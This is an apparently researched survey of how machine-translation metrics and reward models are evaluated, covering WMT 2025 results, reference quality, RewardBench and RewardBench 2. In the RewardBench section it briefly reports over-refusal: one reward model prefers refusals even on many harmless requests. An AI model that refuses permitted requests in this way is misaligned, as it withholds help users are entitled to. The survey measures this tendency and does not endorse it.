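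The source-only and reference-only sentinels, which ranked 13th and 15th of 26 under pooled Pearson on this data, score exactly zero under PDP. The translation-only sentinel fell from sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy to 16th under PDP. It fell from 12th to 21st on Japanese–Chinese but rose from tenth to seventh on English–Spanish. Dilanni and Deutsch trust the English–Spanish result less because so many of the translations were perfect. Human scores tied so often there that the accuracies of all 26 metrics lay between 68.0% and 68.9%, which makes the accuracy ranking a weak basis for comparison.

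The sentinel's fall is a success only if a judge of fluency alone should rank low, and the researchers acknowledge that they think accuracy errors should weigh more. A second check does not need that assumption. Other annotators had rescored the WMT 2023 English–German translations twice, and one would expect humans to agree with each other more than a metric agrees with them. PDP ranked the two rescorings first and second, with 0.568 and 0.548 against 0.501 for the best metric, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports that, on WMT's 2022 English–German data, PDP also orders metrics almost exactly as a later measure of saved annotation work does.

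Pearson's formula brings back some of the sensitivity to extreme values that Mathur and colleagues exposed in 2020. In the small example, the 0.997 is due almost entirely to one translation with a score of −25. When Dilanni and Deutsch added random noise to a perfect copy of the human scores, PDP and pooled Pearson fell the least. When they changed a single score to an extreme value, those two fell more than the other measures. The researchers consider sensitivity to extreme values the lesser problem, because all human scores contain noise, while a developer can spot extreme values by inspection and cap them.

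## The WMT 2025 shared task: 48 evaluators compared with human scores

The best evaluators at WMT 2025 were very different under its two measures, SPA for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments. Lavie and colleagues, who report the results, call the segment-level ranking surprising and can only partly explain it.

### From source texts to ranks

The organizers took texts from news, short stories, social-media posts and video transcripts, and selected hard ones with a program that predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone. Segments were now paragraphs rather than single sentences. The test covered 16 language pairs. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of them, and the other two, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references.

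For each language pair, the organizers used automatic metrics to choose about 20 translation systems, with a slight preference for small open models. Systems with bad metric scores were less likely to be scored by annotators, so the sample may have a mild form of the flaw in Microsoft's BLEU-filtered data.

Annotators scored only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. They used MQM for Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean and ESA for the other 14 language pairs. For the ESA pairs, two people independently scored every translation, but the second set of scores arrived too late for most of the analysis, so the main results measure agreement with a single annotation of each translation.

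The 48 evaluators were nine baselines, 27 entries from research teams, and 12 general LLMs that the organizers prompted for a score without examples or extra training. Three entries covered only three language pairs, so the main comparison includes the other 45 evaluators.

The organizers turned agreement scores into ranks by running a significance test on every pair of evaluators. Starting from the highest score, they gave each evaluator rank 1 until they reached one that differed significantly (p < 0.05) from an evaluator above it. That evaluator started rank 2, and so on. Rank 18 therefore means the 18th group, and two evaluators in neighboring groups may not differ significantly from each other.

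### The best evaluators of systems and of segments

The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references, with ranks in brackets.

| Evaluator | Sees the reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| TASER-Ref, prompted | yes | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4, prompted | no | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
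| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| COMET-22, trained | yes | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
| Translation-only sentinel | no | 0.572 (16) | 0.494 (17) |
| CometKiwi-22, trained | no | 0.526 (18) | 0.484 (20) |
| Source-only sentinel | no | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

GPT-4.1 ranked first at the system level but 18th at the segment level. YiSi-1, a metric from 2019, ranked first at the segment level and fourth at the system level. It compares numerical representations of the words in the translation with those in the reference. chrF and BLEU also beat every trained metric at the segment level, although chrF only counts the character sequences that the two texts share. TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, was the only evaluator near the top of both rankings.

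The organizers note that the sentinels ranked low, as they should. But at the segment level, the translation-only sentinel, which cannot check a translation against its source, scored higher than all 12 LLM judges the organizers prompted.

The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its segment-level accuracy of 0.193 should be the share of pairs that the annotators tied. An evaluator that guessed at random and never tied would be right on half of the other 81%, for an accuracy of about 0.40. YiSi-1's 0.558 is modestly better than that. Claude 4 scored 0.352, which is worse than random guessing, but it came second at the system level.

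### Noise, bias and ties

Averaging is one explanation for the split. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The Statistical Advantage of Automatic NLG Metrics at the System Level*, treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy estimates of a system's quality, and metrics as biased estimates with little noise. If an evaluator's errors have a bias b and a random part with standard deviation σ, the average over n segments has an expected squared error of

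b² + σ² / n.

More segments shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

Suppose system 1 is truly 2 points better than system 2 on every segment, and an evaluator estimates the difference with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 20 points.

| | Chance of the right order on one segment | Chance of the right order after 400 segments |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 54% | 98% |
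| 3-point bias towards system 2 | 48% | 16% |

The bias is barely visible on single segments, but it decides the comparison of the systems.

GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi-22, a trained metric that works without references, fit this pattern. Their segment accuracies are almost the same, but GPT-4.1 was the best evaluator of systems, while CometKiwi-22 did little better than the source-only sentinel. This difference would make sense if GPT-4.1's errors were mostly scattered and CometKiwi-22's mostly favoured particular systems, but the organizers did not separate the two kinds of error. COMET-family metrics agreed better with humans after the organizers removed translation systems that developers had probably tuned using metrics, which suggests bias in that family.

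When two systems are compared with a metric, a significance test on the metric's scores accounts for noise in those scores but cannot detect bias. In the 2025 data, a gap of 0.87 BLEU gave an 80% chance that the difference was statistically significant on BLEU scores. For an 80% chance that human scores also showed a significant difference, the gap had to be 3.0. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the two thresholds were 1.5 and 6.1 points.

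Ties probably lower the LLM judges' segment-level scores further. In a hypothetical set of 100 translation pairs, humans tie 20. A judge with coarse scores ties half of all pairs at random, so it matches 10 of the human ties. Of the 40 pairs that both it and the humans order, it puts 80% in the human order, for a total of 42 correct. A finely graded metric that never ties orders only 65% of the 80 untied pairs correctly, but its total is 52. The metric scores higher even though the judge is more reliable on the pairs it orders. Tie calibration cannot break the judge's ties, as the case of GEMBA-MQM showed. Averaging over hundreds of segments removes nearly all ties, so they don't lower the judge's system-level score.

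Claude 4 probably lost most of its segment-level points by giving tied scores to translations that the annotators scored differently. It could hardly have ranked systems so well if its scores carried no information about individual translations. The organizers did not test this explanation.

The two leaders also differ in their access to references, since none of the 12 LLM judges saw one. MetricX-25, a fine-tuned language model, took part both with and without the reference. The reference raised its segment accuracy from 0.524 to 0.539 and its SPA from 0.681 to 0.727. TASER's version with references beat its version without them by 0.05 on segments, but it also led by 0.035 on the two language pairs that had no references, so much of that lead must come from something else. On those two pairs, where the older metrics could not take part, GPT-4.1 rose from 18th to fourth on segments with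 a score of 0.496.

To test whether SPA had caused the odd results, the organizers replaced it with plain pairwise accuracy over systems. No evaluator's score changed by more than 0.033, and GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849. SPA averages segment scores, which is not the correct way to compute BLEU or chrF for a whole system, but both metrics scored nearly the same under plain accuracy, which doesn't use that averaging. The main difference was that the number of distinguishable groups fell from 20 under SPA to 10 under plain accuracy.

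Lavie and colleagues also list possible causes that they did not test: harder and longer texts, fewer segments, and a wider variety of languages and translation quality. Fewer segments make every score less certain, but would not obviously favor chrF over COMET. Length is a more plausible cause, because trained metrics learned from past WMT data, which consisted of single sentences. To avoid this problem, one entry, SEGALE-QE, split paragraphs into sentences before applying MetricX. It scored 0.509 on segments, while MetricX-25 without references, which did not split paragraphs, scored 0.524. This comparison is not controlled, but it does not support the length explanation. The choice of inputs may also have favored chrF, because the organizers used chrF itself to find the inputs on which translations differed most.

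### Weak references

The older metrics' success depended on good reference translations. When annotators scored the reference alongside the systems, it ranked first without a tie in five language pairs. In three others it ranked near the middle, for example 11th to 13th of 19 for English–Chinese. System-level agreement with human scores was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in those three pairs than in the first five for YiSi-1, BERTScore, BLEU, spBLEU and chrF, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22.

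The groups also differ in language, so not all of the drop is due to the references. GPT-4.1, which never saw a reference, lost 0.03. Several smaller LLMs gained between 0.14 and 0.20, perhaps because they handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic.

Weak references are no longer unusual. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT's MQM data for 2022 to 2024. The human reference was the best translation in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. The two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. Those percentages alone are a poor guide to quality because annotators differ in strictness. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still ranked first.

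Kim and colleagues tested metrics by keeping a translation fixed and damaging the reference in seven ways, including typos, added sentences and reversed negations. A sound metric should seldom score the translation higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. When the reference was in the wrong language, xCOMET-XXL scored the translation higher in 12% of cases and MetricX-24-XXL in 14%, while chrF and BERTScore almost never did.

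Swapped names produced the most extreme results. In 98% of cases, chrF was higher with the wrong name in the reference, by an average of 43 points out of 100. A changed name alone could not cause such a large difference. GPT-5.5 produced these damaged references and may have changed other wording too, or the comparison may have some other flaw. The paper's claim that no metric detects wrong names needs a cleaner experiment.

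### Catastrophic translations

High agreement with human scores at the system level also hid failures on the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues call a translation catastrophic if its ESA score is below 10. Many of the 2025 cases were in the wrong language variety or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The automatic filter that selected systems for human evaluation had not flagged these cases.

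The organizers gave each evaluator the score threshold that worked best for it on the test data, which makes the results optimistic. They then computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic) and recall (the share of catastrophic translations that the evaluator flags).

| F1, in % | English–Arabic | English–Bhojpuri | English–Serbian | English–Icelandic |
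|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| YiSi-1 | 79 | 43 | 47 | 43 |
| TASER without reference | 76 | 36 | 23 | 45 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

On English–Serbian, the second annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and chrF scored 17%. TASER without the reference scored 23%, although it was in the second group of evaluators at the system level.

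The F1 scores in the Arabic column make the evaluators look better at detecting catastrophic translations than they are. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, an evaluator that flags every translation has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The source-only sentinel and 18 other evaluators all scored exactly 76%, which is what flagging every translation would give if about 61% were catastrophic. chrF's 80% is only slightly better than that.

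Even the human figures vary greatly between language pairs. The second annotator reached only 24% on English–Estonian and 13% on English–Russian. The two annotators evidently disagreed about which translations were that bad, so a low score on those pairs is weak evidence that an evaluator is poor.

### Human annotators as a ceiling

Agreement between two annotators can serve as a standard for judging evaluators. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, applied this standard to WMT data from 2020 to 2024. They treated one set of MQM annotations as the correct answers and ranked the other human annotations alongside the metrics. No annotator could contribute to both the correct answers and the ranked annotations, because agreement with their own scores would have inflated the human results.

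In the 2020 data, the other MQM annotators ranked highest. But in the 2023 English–German data, GEMBA-MQM had an SPA of 0.945, higher than the three competing sets of MQM annotations, which had 0.935, 0.932 and 0.889. At the segment level, the trained metric MetricX-23-QE reached 62.5%, compared with 58.4% for the best human set.

An evaluator can agree with a human annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Suppose each of two annotators puts 80% of translation pairs in the right order, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A perfect evaluator would agree with either of them 80% of the time. So 68% is the score a single annotator would get, and an evaluator can score higher. An evaluator with 74% agreement would be right on 90% of pairs, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

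That conclusion fails if the evaluator shares the annotators' errors. An evaluator that copied every mistake of the first annotator would agree with that annotator on 100% of pairs and still be right on only 80%. Proietti and colleagues take this possibility seriously because trained metrics learn from WMT's earlier annotations. They cite a metric that achieved exceptionally high agreement after its developers explicitly tuned it to match the raters behind the official scores. A metric that outranks a human annotator may judge better, or it may only have learned the raters' scoring habits.

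They see several other reasons not to declare parity. Tie-calibrated accuracy favours finely graded scores, but people give round ones. The 2023 English–German comparison rests on 145 segments, and most human annotators landed in the same group as BLEU at the system level, which suggests poor annotation. The texts may also have been too easy. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, a sentinel metric that sees only the translation did as well at the system level as the ESA annotators. WMT's harder 2025 texts partly address that last concern, and on them the second annotator was better than any evaluator at finding catastrophic Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian translations.

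*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different ways of collecting human judgments produced inconsistent rankings of the same translation systems. How closely an evaluator matches the human ranking at WMT therefore depends on how WMT collects its human judgments.

### New labels and references in 2026

WMT changed both the human labels and the references for 2026. In the contrastive protocol, annotators score three translations side by side, which brings their task closer to the segment-level measure's comparison of translations of the same segment. *Contrastive ESA* tested the protocol on English–Japanese texts with nine translation models and a human translation. Showing three translations instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. However, annotators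 did not become more consistent with themselves. When they scored a duplicate translation, their two scores differed by an average of 10.5 points with three translations on screen and 9.7 with one.

The layout also affected the ranking a little. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one output at a time and third when they saw three. A stronger translation on the same screen had a very small but consistent effect on the other translations' scores. The new scores move in steps of 5, which probably produces more human ties than a free slider. If so, LLM judges that give coarse scores could get better segment-level results in 2026 without judging any better.

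WMT lists 21 language pairs for the 2026 evaluation task. The organizers dropped English–Korean because they could not get human scores for it, and English–Japanese because they might not get them. WMT (2026) names GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash as planned baselines alongside BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1, so the official results should show whether the 2025 split persists with newer judges.

*Pterodactyl* predates those results and describes an entry built on GPT-5.4. The entry's developers had to set a cut-off for error-free segments without knowing whether contrastive scores would be higher or lower than ordinary ESA scores. They therefore preferred a prompt whose accuracy changed little over a range of cut-offs to one whose accuracy peaked higher but over a narrower range.

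WMT also stopped relying on reference translations written from scratch. Its references in 2026 are mostly machine translations that people corrected, or "pseudo-references" that software generated and selected. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes building pseudo-references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference of any kind. Seven translation models produced candidates, and metrics that need no reference scored them. At first, the team kept the candidate with the best combined rank.

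Language-identification software then flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and the metrics had scored the fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language removed all such cases. Measured against the 2025 human scores, the same metrics had ordered only 56% to 58% of translation pairs correctly, so the choice among the remaining candidates was still unreliable.

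WMT released its 2026 human scores after Kanojia and colleagues had finished their work, and they report an early result for one metric, chrF. They used it to rank 38 translation systems against their pseudo-references, then compared that ranking with the human one. Kendall's tau was 0.63, which means about 82% of system pairs were in the same order in both rankings if ties are rare. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, they could rank 30 systems against either reference. Tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations.

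For chrF, machine-made references worked as well as human ones in the languages that had both. Languages with no human reference are a harder case, and they include Kazakh and Belarusian, where the selection had gone most badly wrong. Scoring is also circular when a system being evaluated supplies some of the references. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the machine-made references and had the highest chrF score of any system, but human annotators ranked it eighth.

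## RewardBench and RewardBench 2: accuracy at picking the preferred answer

Until 2024, developers of reward models had no common test and usually checked a new model against votes held back from older preference datasets. Annotators for those datasets disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60% to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) instead built *RewardBench* from pairs in which one answer is verifiably worse, for example because it contains a bug or a false statement. They argued that a good reward model should get all such pairs right.

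### How the first RewardBench built and scored its pairs

The benchmark has 2,985 pairs in four categories, mostly taken from existing test data.

| Category | Pairs | Typical chosen answer | Typical rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | GPT-4 Turbo's reply | Reply of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A reply to the user's request | A fluent reply to a slightly different request |
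| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a dangerous request, or help with a harmless one that sounds dangerous | The opposite behaviour |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Human-written math solution, or correct code | A model's wrong solution, or code with a bug |

A category's score is the share of its pairs that the reward model wins by scoring the chosen answer higher, except that in Reasoning the 447 math pairs count as much as the 984 code pairs. The overall score averages the categories, together with a fifth one made of older preference data at half weight. For ArmoRM, the best open model in the paper, this gives

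(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

An average score doesn't show whether a model favours complying too often or refusing too often. UltraRM-13b tended to favour complying. It preferred the helpful reply in 95% of pairs with harmless requests, but the refusal in only 18% of pairs with dangerous ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leaned towards refusing, preferring the helpful reply in only 42% of the harmless pairs and the refusal in 93% of the dangerous ones.

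### Telling the answers apart by style

Most of the leading models got more than 95% of the Chat pairs right. Some of that accuracy may have little to do with content, because the responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B also differ in length, formatting and tone. Liu, Yao and colleagues (*RM-Bench*, 2024) point out that a reward model can do well on such pairs just by recognizing a strong language model's style.

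The math pairs have a similar weakness. People wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. *AceMath* (2024) suggests that this partly explains accuracies above 95%. A reward model could pick the solution with fewer steps without checking the algebra, a risk that *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also mentions. On RewardMATH, a later test in which GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions and each was compared with nine wrong ones, most reward models scored around 30% or less. Random guessing would score 10% on that test instead of 50%, so style explains only part of the drop.

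Some RewardBench pairs contain answers that are similar in style. On these, Starling-RM-34B picked the preferred answer in 91% of ordinary instruction-following pairs, but in only 31% of pairs where the rejected answer was a good reply to a related question. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so some feature of the rejected answers must have led the model to score them higher.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by having GPT-4o write both answers for most items, with errors in one. They produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, was right only 46.6% of the time. Another reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48, the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" 4.47, and a longer version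 of the wrong sentence 4.66.

Some of those failures are probably labeling errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) ran 114 models on several benchmarks and flagged a label if stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with it. It flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hardest chat items, compared with 3% to 12% in the benchmark's other hard categories. Many of these items pair a very short correct answer with a detailed one that has a small flaw, and a reader might reasonably prefer the detailed one.

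They also flagged 13% of the Chat pairs they analysed in the first RewardBench. In one pair, the prompt is to play a climber on the summit of Everest and describe the climber's emotions. The "chosen" answer opens by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the "rejected" one plays the part. The label came from the two models' general win rates, but the stronger model gave the worse answer to this prompt.

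### New prompts and new checks in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first RewardBench, took most of the prompts for RewardBench 2 from a new source. Earlier benchmarks borrowed prompts from tests that developers also run on finished chatbots, so if a reward model predicts chatbot results well, it may be because of familiarity with the shared prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot and agreed to share. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests and cut about 3,000 candidates to 1,865.

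| Domain | Items | Source of right and wrong answers | Check by the researchers | Labels flagged by Land and Bikel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary answers, plus answers from models told to make subtle errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree | 10% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | One answer obeys an added constraint, three break it | A program, then people | 21% |
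| Math | 183 | Majority vote over many sampled solutions gives the right result | People, every item | 9% |
| Safety | 450 | One answer declines a problematic request, three comply | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people | 7% |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly rewritten prompt | People checked the method, not every item | 10% |
| Ties | 102 | Several right answers and many wrong ones | People | Not audited |

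Several of these choices deal with the problem of style. For precise instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that differences in overall quality don't reveal which one meets the constraint. In the other domains the answers come from a mix of models, partly because reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues measured this on 977 prompts with answers from eight models. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (the Allen Institute for AI's own model series) each ranked answers from their own model family higher than other reward models did.

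RewardBench 2 reports that reward models spot planted factual errors more easily than errors a model makes naturally. The benchmark includes both kinds because natural errors alone would have provided too few items.

A known weakness of the Focus method is that the answer marked wrong can still help the user. The first RewardBench had pairs of the same design, and Land and Bikel describe one in which a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The answer marked correct is vague, while the one marked wrong, probably written for a question about warping, recommends glue, a hotter surface and slower printing, which would also help this user.

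A flagged label deserves another look but is not necessarily wrong. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, 81% of flagged labels were judged wrong or debatable, but the judge was another language model, GPT-5.4. The 21% for precise instruction following still matters because reward models also score lowest in that domain.

### One right answer among four

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right and three wrong answers and gets credit only if the right one comes first. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs. One can also view the item as three pairs that share the right answer, all of which the model must win. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on reward models that compare answers in writing, scores the items exactly this way. If a model wins 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it wins all three with probability

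0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. To reach 90% on items with four answers, it would have to win 96.5% of pairs.

A scorer's errors on the three pairs in a four-answer item are not independent, because a right answer that gets a very low score loses all three pairs at once. This concentrates the failures in fewer items. A random scorer wins each pair half the time, so independence would predict 12.5% accuracy on these items, but its actual accuracy is 25%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 78% on four-answer items.

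Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9 on the first benchmark and 72.6 on the second. The change from two answers per question to four could produce a fall of that size even if the new questions were no harder, because a model that picks the better answer in 88.9% of pairs would beat all three rejected answers about 70% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The lower scores do leave more room to tell good models apart.

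The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of the 160 instruction-following items counts about three times as much as each of the 495 Focus items.

### Questions with several right answers

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. The score depends partly on whether the model rates every right answer above every wrong one, and partly on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

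Suppose a reward model scores answers to a prompt asking for a colour of the rainbow, and gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "violet" 4.2. If it gives "brown" 3.9, the order is correct, but the gap between violet and brown (0.3) is smaller than the gap between red and violet (0.8). A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward from switching violet to red than from correcting brown to violet. If the model gives "brown" 2.0 instead, the gap between violet and brown grows to 2.2, and the model passes both parts of the test. Unlike tie calibration in translation, this test needs no fitted threshold, because it compares two gaps on the same prompt.

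### Predicting best-of-n results

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts usefulness by using 113 reward models for best-of-n selection. A fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The researchers then graded the answer that each reward model rated highest. Benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average scores across the seven tests. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and the math domain predicted results on math and coding tests especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

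The researchers chose the weak generator deliberately. When they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. Even the seven tests no longer correlated with one another. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to policies that often fail, and it might be much lower for policies that usually succeed.

### Predicting the results of training

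Training takes more compute, so the second experiment used only 17 reward models. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, this time trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for RLHF. PPO trains the policy to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model had reached 60.3.

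| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-n result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

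Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark did identify the deliberately spoiled models, but this has little practical use because nobody would have chosen them.

The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores but trained nearly the worst policies. One of them scored 72.9 but raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The term "model family" is ambiguous here because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model and differ in the later training that turned it into a chatbot. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage, and they advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the top model.

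The researchers do not establish why lineage matters. The Llama-based models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers in best-of-n selection, so they could evidently judge the policy before training, and the problems must have arisen as training changed it. The scale of the scores may also matter, since a fixed penalty restrains the policy less when the rewards are larger. The researchers saw the same gap when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty, but they do not report runs with a stronger penalty. The sample is also small, with only three reward models from one alternative lineage, and the experiment excluded reward models that used a different tokenizer from Tulu's.

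The individual results for the 17 models give the following Pearson correlations with the benchmark score.

| Reward models included | Best-of-n result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on reversed labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |

This is the outlier problem that Mathur and colleagues found in translation. Including three very bad reward models changes the correlation from strongly negative to strongly positive. The negative value comes mostly from the Llama-based models, so it would not hold for a developer who compares only reward models of the right lineage, for whom benchmark scores above about 50 predict almost nothing. Without the three outliers, the best-of-n correlation drops but stays clearly positive.

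Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the 17 models on RM-Bench, the first RewardBench and a benchmark by another group, so their choice of questions is not the problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) and *R-Align* (2026) also report that reward models of similar accuracy can train policies of different quality. Later tests of these benchmarks found negative correlations.

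### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy ignores the size of score differences, so the reward model that preferred the correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat by 0.01 would get no more credit for a margin of 10. Best-of-n selection also ignores the margin, which may be one reason RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. PPO uses the scores themselves, so a tiny margin does little to change the policy. Of the benchmark's six domains, only Ties takes margins into account.

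Accuracy also does not measure whether scores are comparable across prompts, which filtering requires. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several reward models and found that the distributions had very different shapes and few were centred on zero. So a threshold that works for one reward model will seldom work for another.

Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers to avoid imposing one group's taste, and they removed types of safety request on which people disagree about the proper response. This makes their labels more reliable, but the test leaves out the many real requests that have no single best answer for everyone.

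### Users who want different things

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Its 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset that lists the points each user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that covered those points and a "rejected" answer that deliberately avoided them. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5 for coverage of the user's points, and the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

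The best of the 22 reward models and LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 paper's table with a score of 84.1, was right on 67% to 72%. The evaluators saw nothing about the user in this main test. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance accuracy to an overlap between personal wishes and general quality.

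The annotators' ratings support that explanation but weaken the claim that the answers differ only in personal fit. Chosen answers scored 4.9 to 5.0 for general helpfulness, and rejected ones scored 4.3 to 4.6.

Adding the user's past questions to the input made the evaluators less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Reward models apparently cannot easily infer what a user wants from the raw history.

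The benchmark shows that general reward models do not account for individual users' preferences. It does not fully test whether it is a mistake to give each pair a single label, because each user contributes only one question and no pair appears with two users who prefer opposite answers. An evaluator with no information about the user could therefore, in theory, get every pair right.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts downstream results. They used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger Qwen model judge the outputs against each user's wishes. The Spearman rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these results was 0.26 for best-of-n selection with 16 answers and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two older personalized test sets were lower, at 0.09 for best-of-n and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

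These numbers do not support the paper's claim that its benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals, but those describe each model's accuracy over roughly a thousand pairs and do not account for the uncertainty from having only six models.

### The leaderboard in 2026

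The Allen Institute for AI runs a public leaderboard on Hugging Face under the account name allenai. In September 2025 the latest change in the file history of allenai's *reward-bench* was the addition of a model called PGRM. The leaderboard was still running in March 2026, according to allenai's *Reward Bench* collection. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the RewardBench 2 paper for 2026 and lists it on its website under a different title, *RewardEval*.

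| Evaluator | Average | Instruction following | Math | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

These scores come from the paper. The two general models date from 2025 and have had several successors, so their scores are a poor guide to current LLM judges. Skywork's model still scored higher than the other trained reward models in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026).

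Land and Bikel found a reason to doubt that lead. Skywork's model agreed with 78% of the preference benchmark labels they had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. An evaluator that judged answers on their merits should seldom agree with wrong labels. The model may have seen benchmark items in its very large training set, which draws on public preference data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check because Skywork has not released the training data, and they stress that the agreement does not prove contamination.

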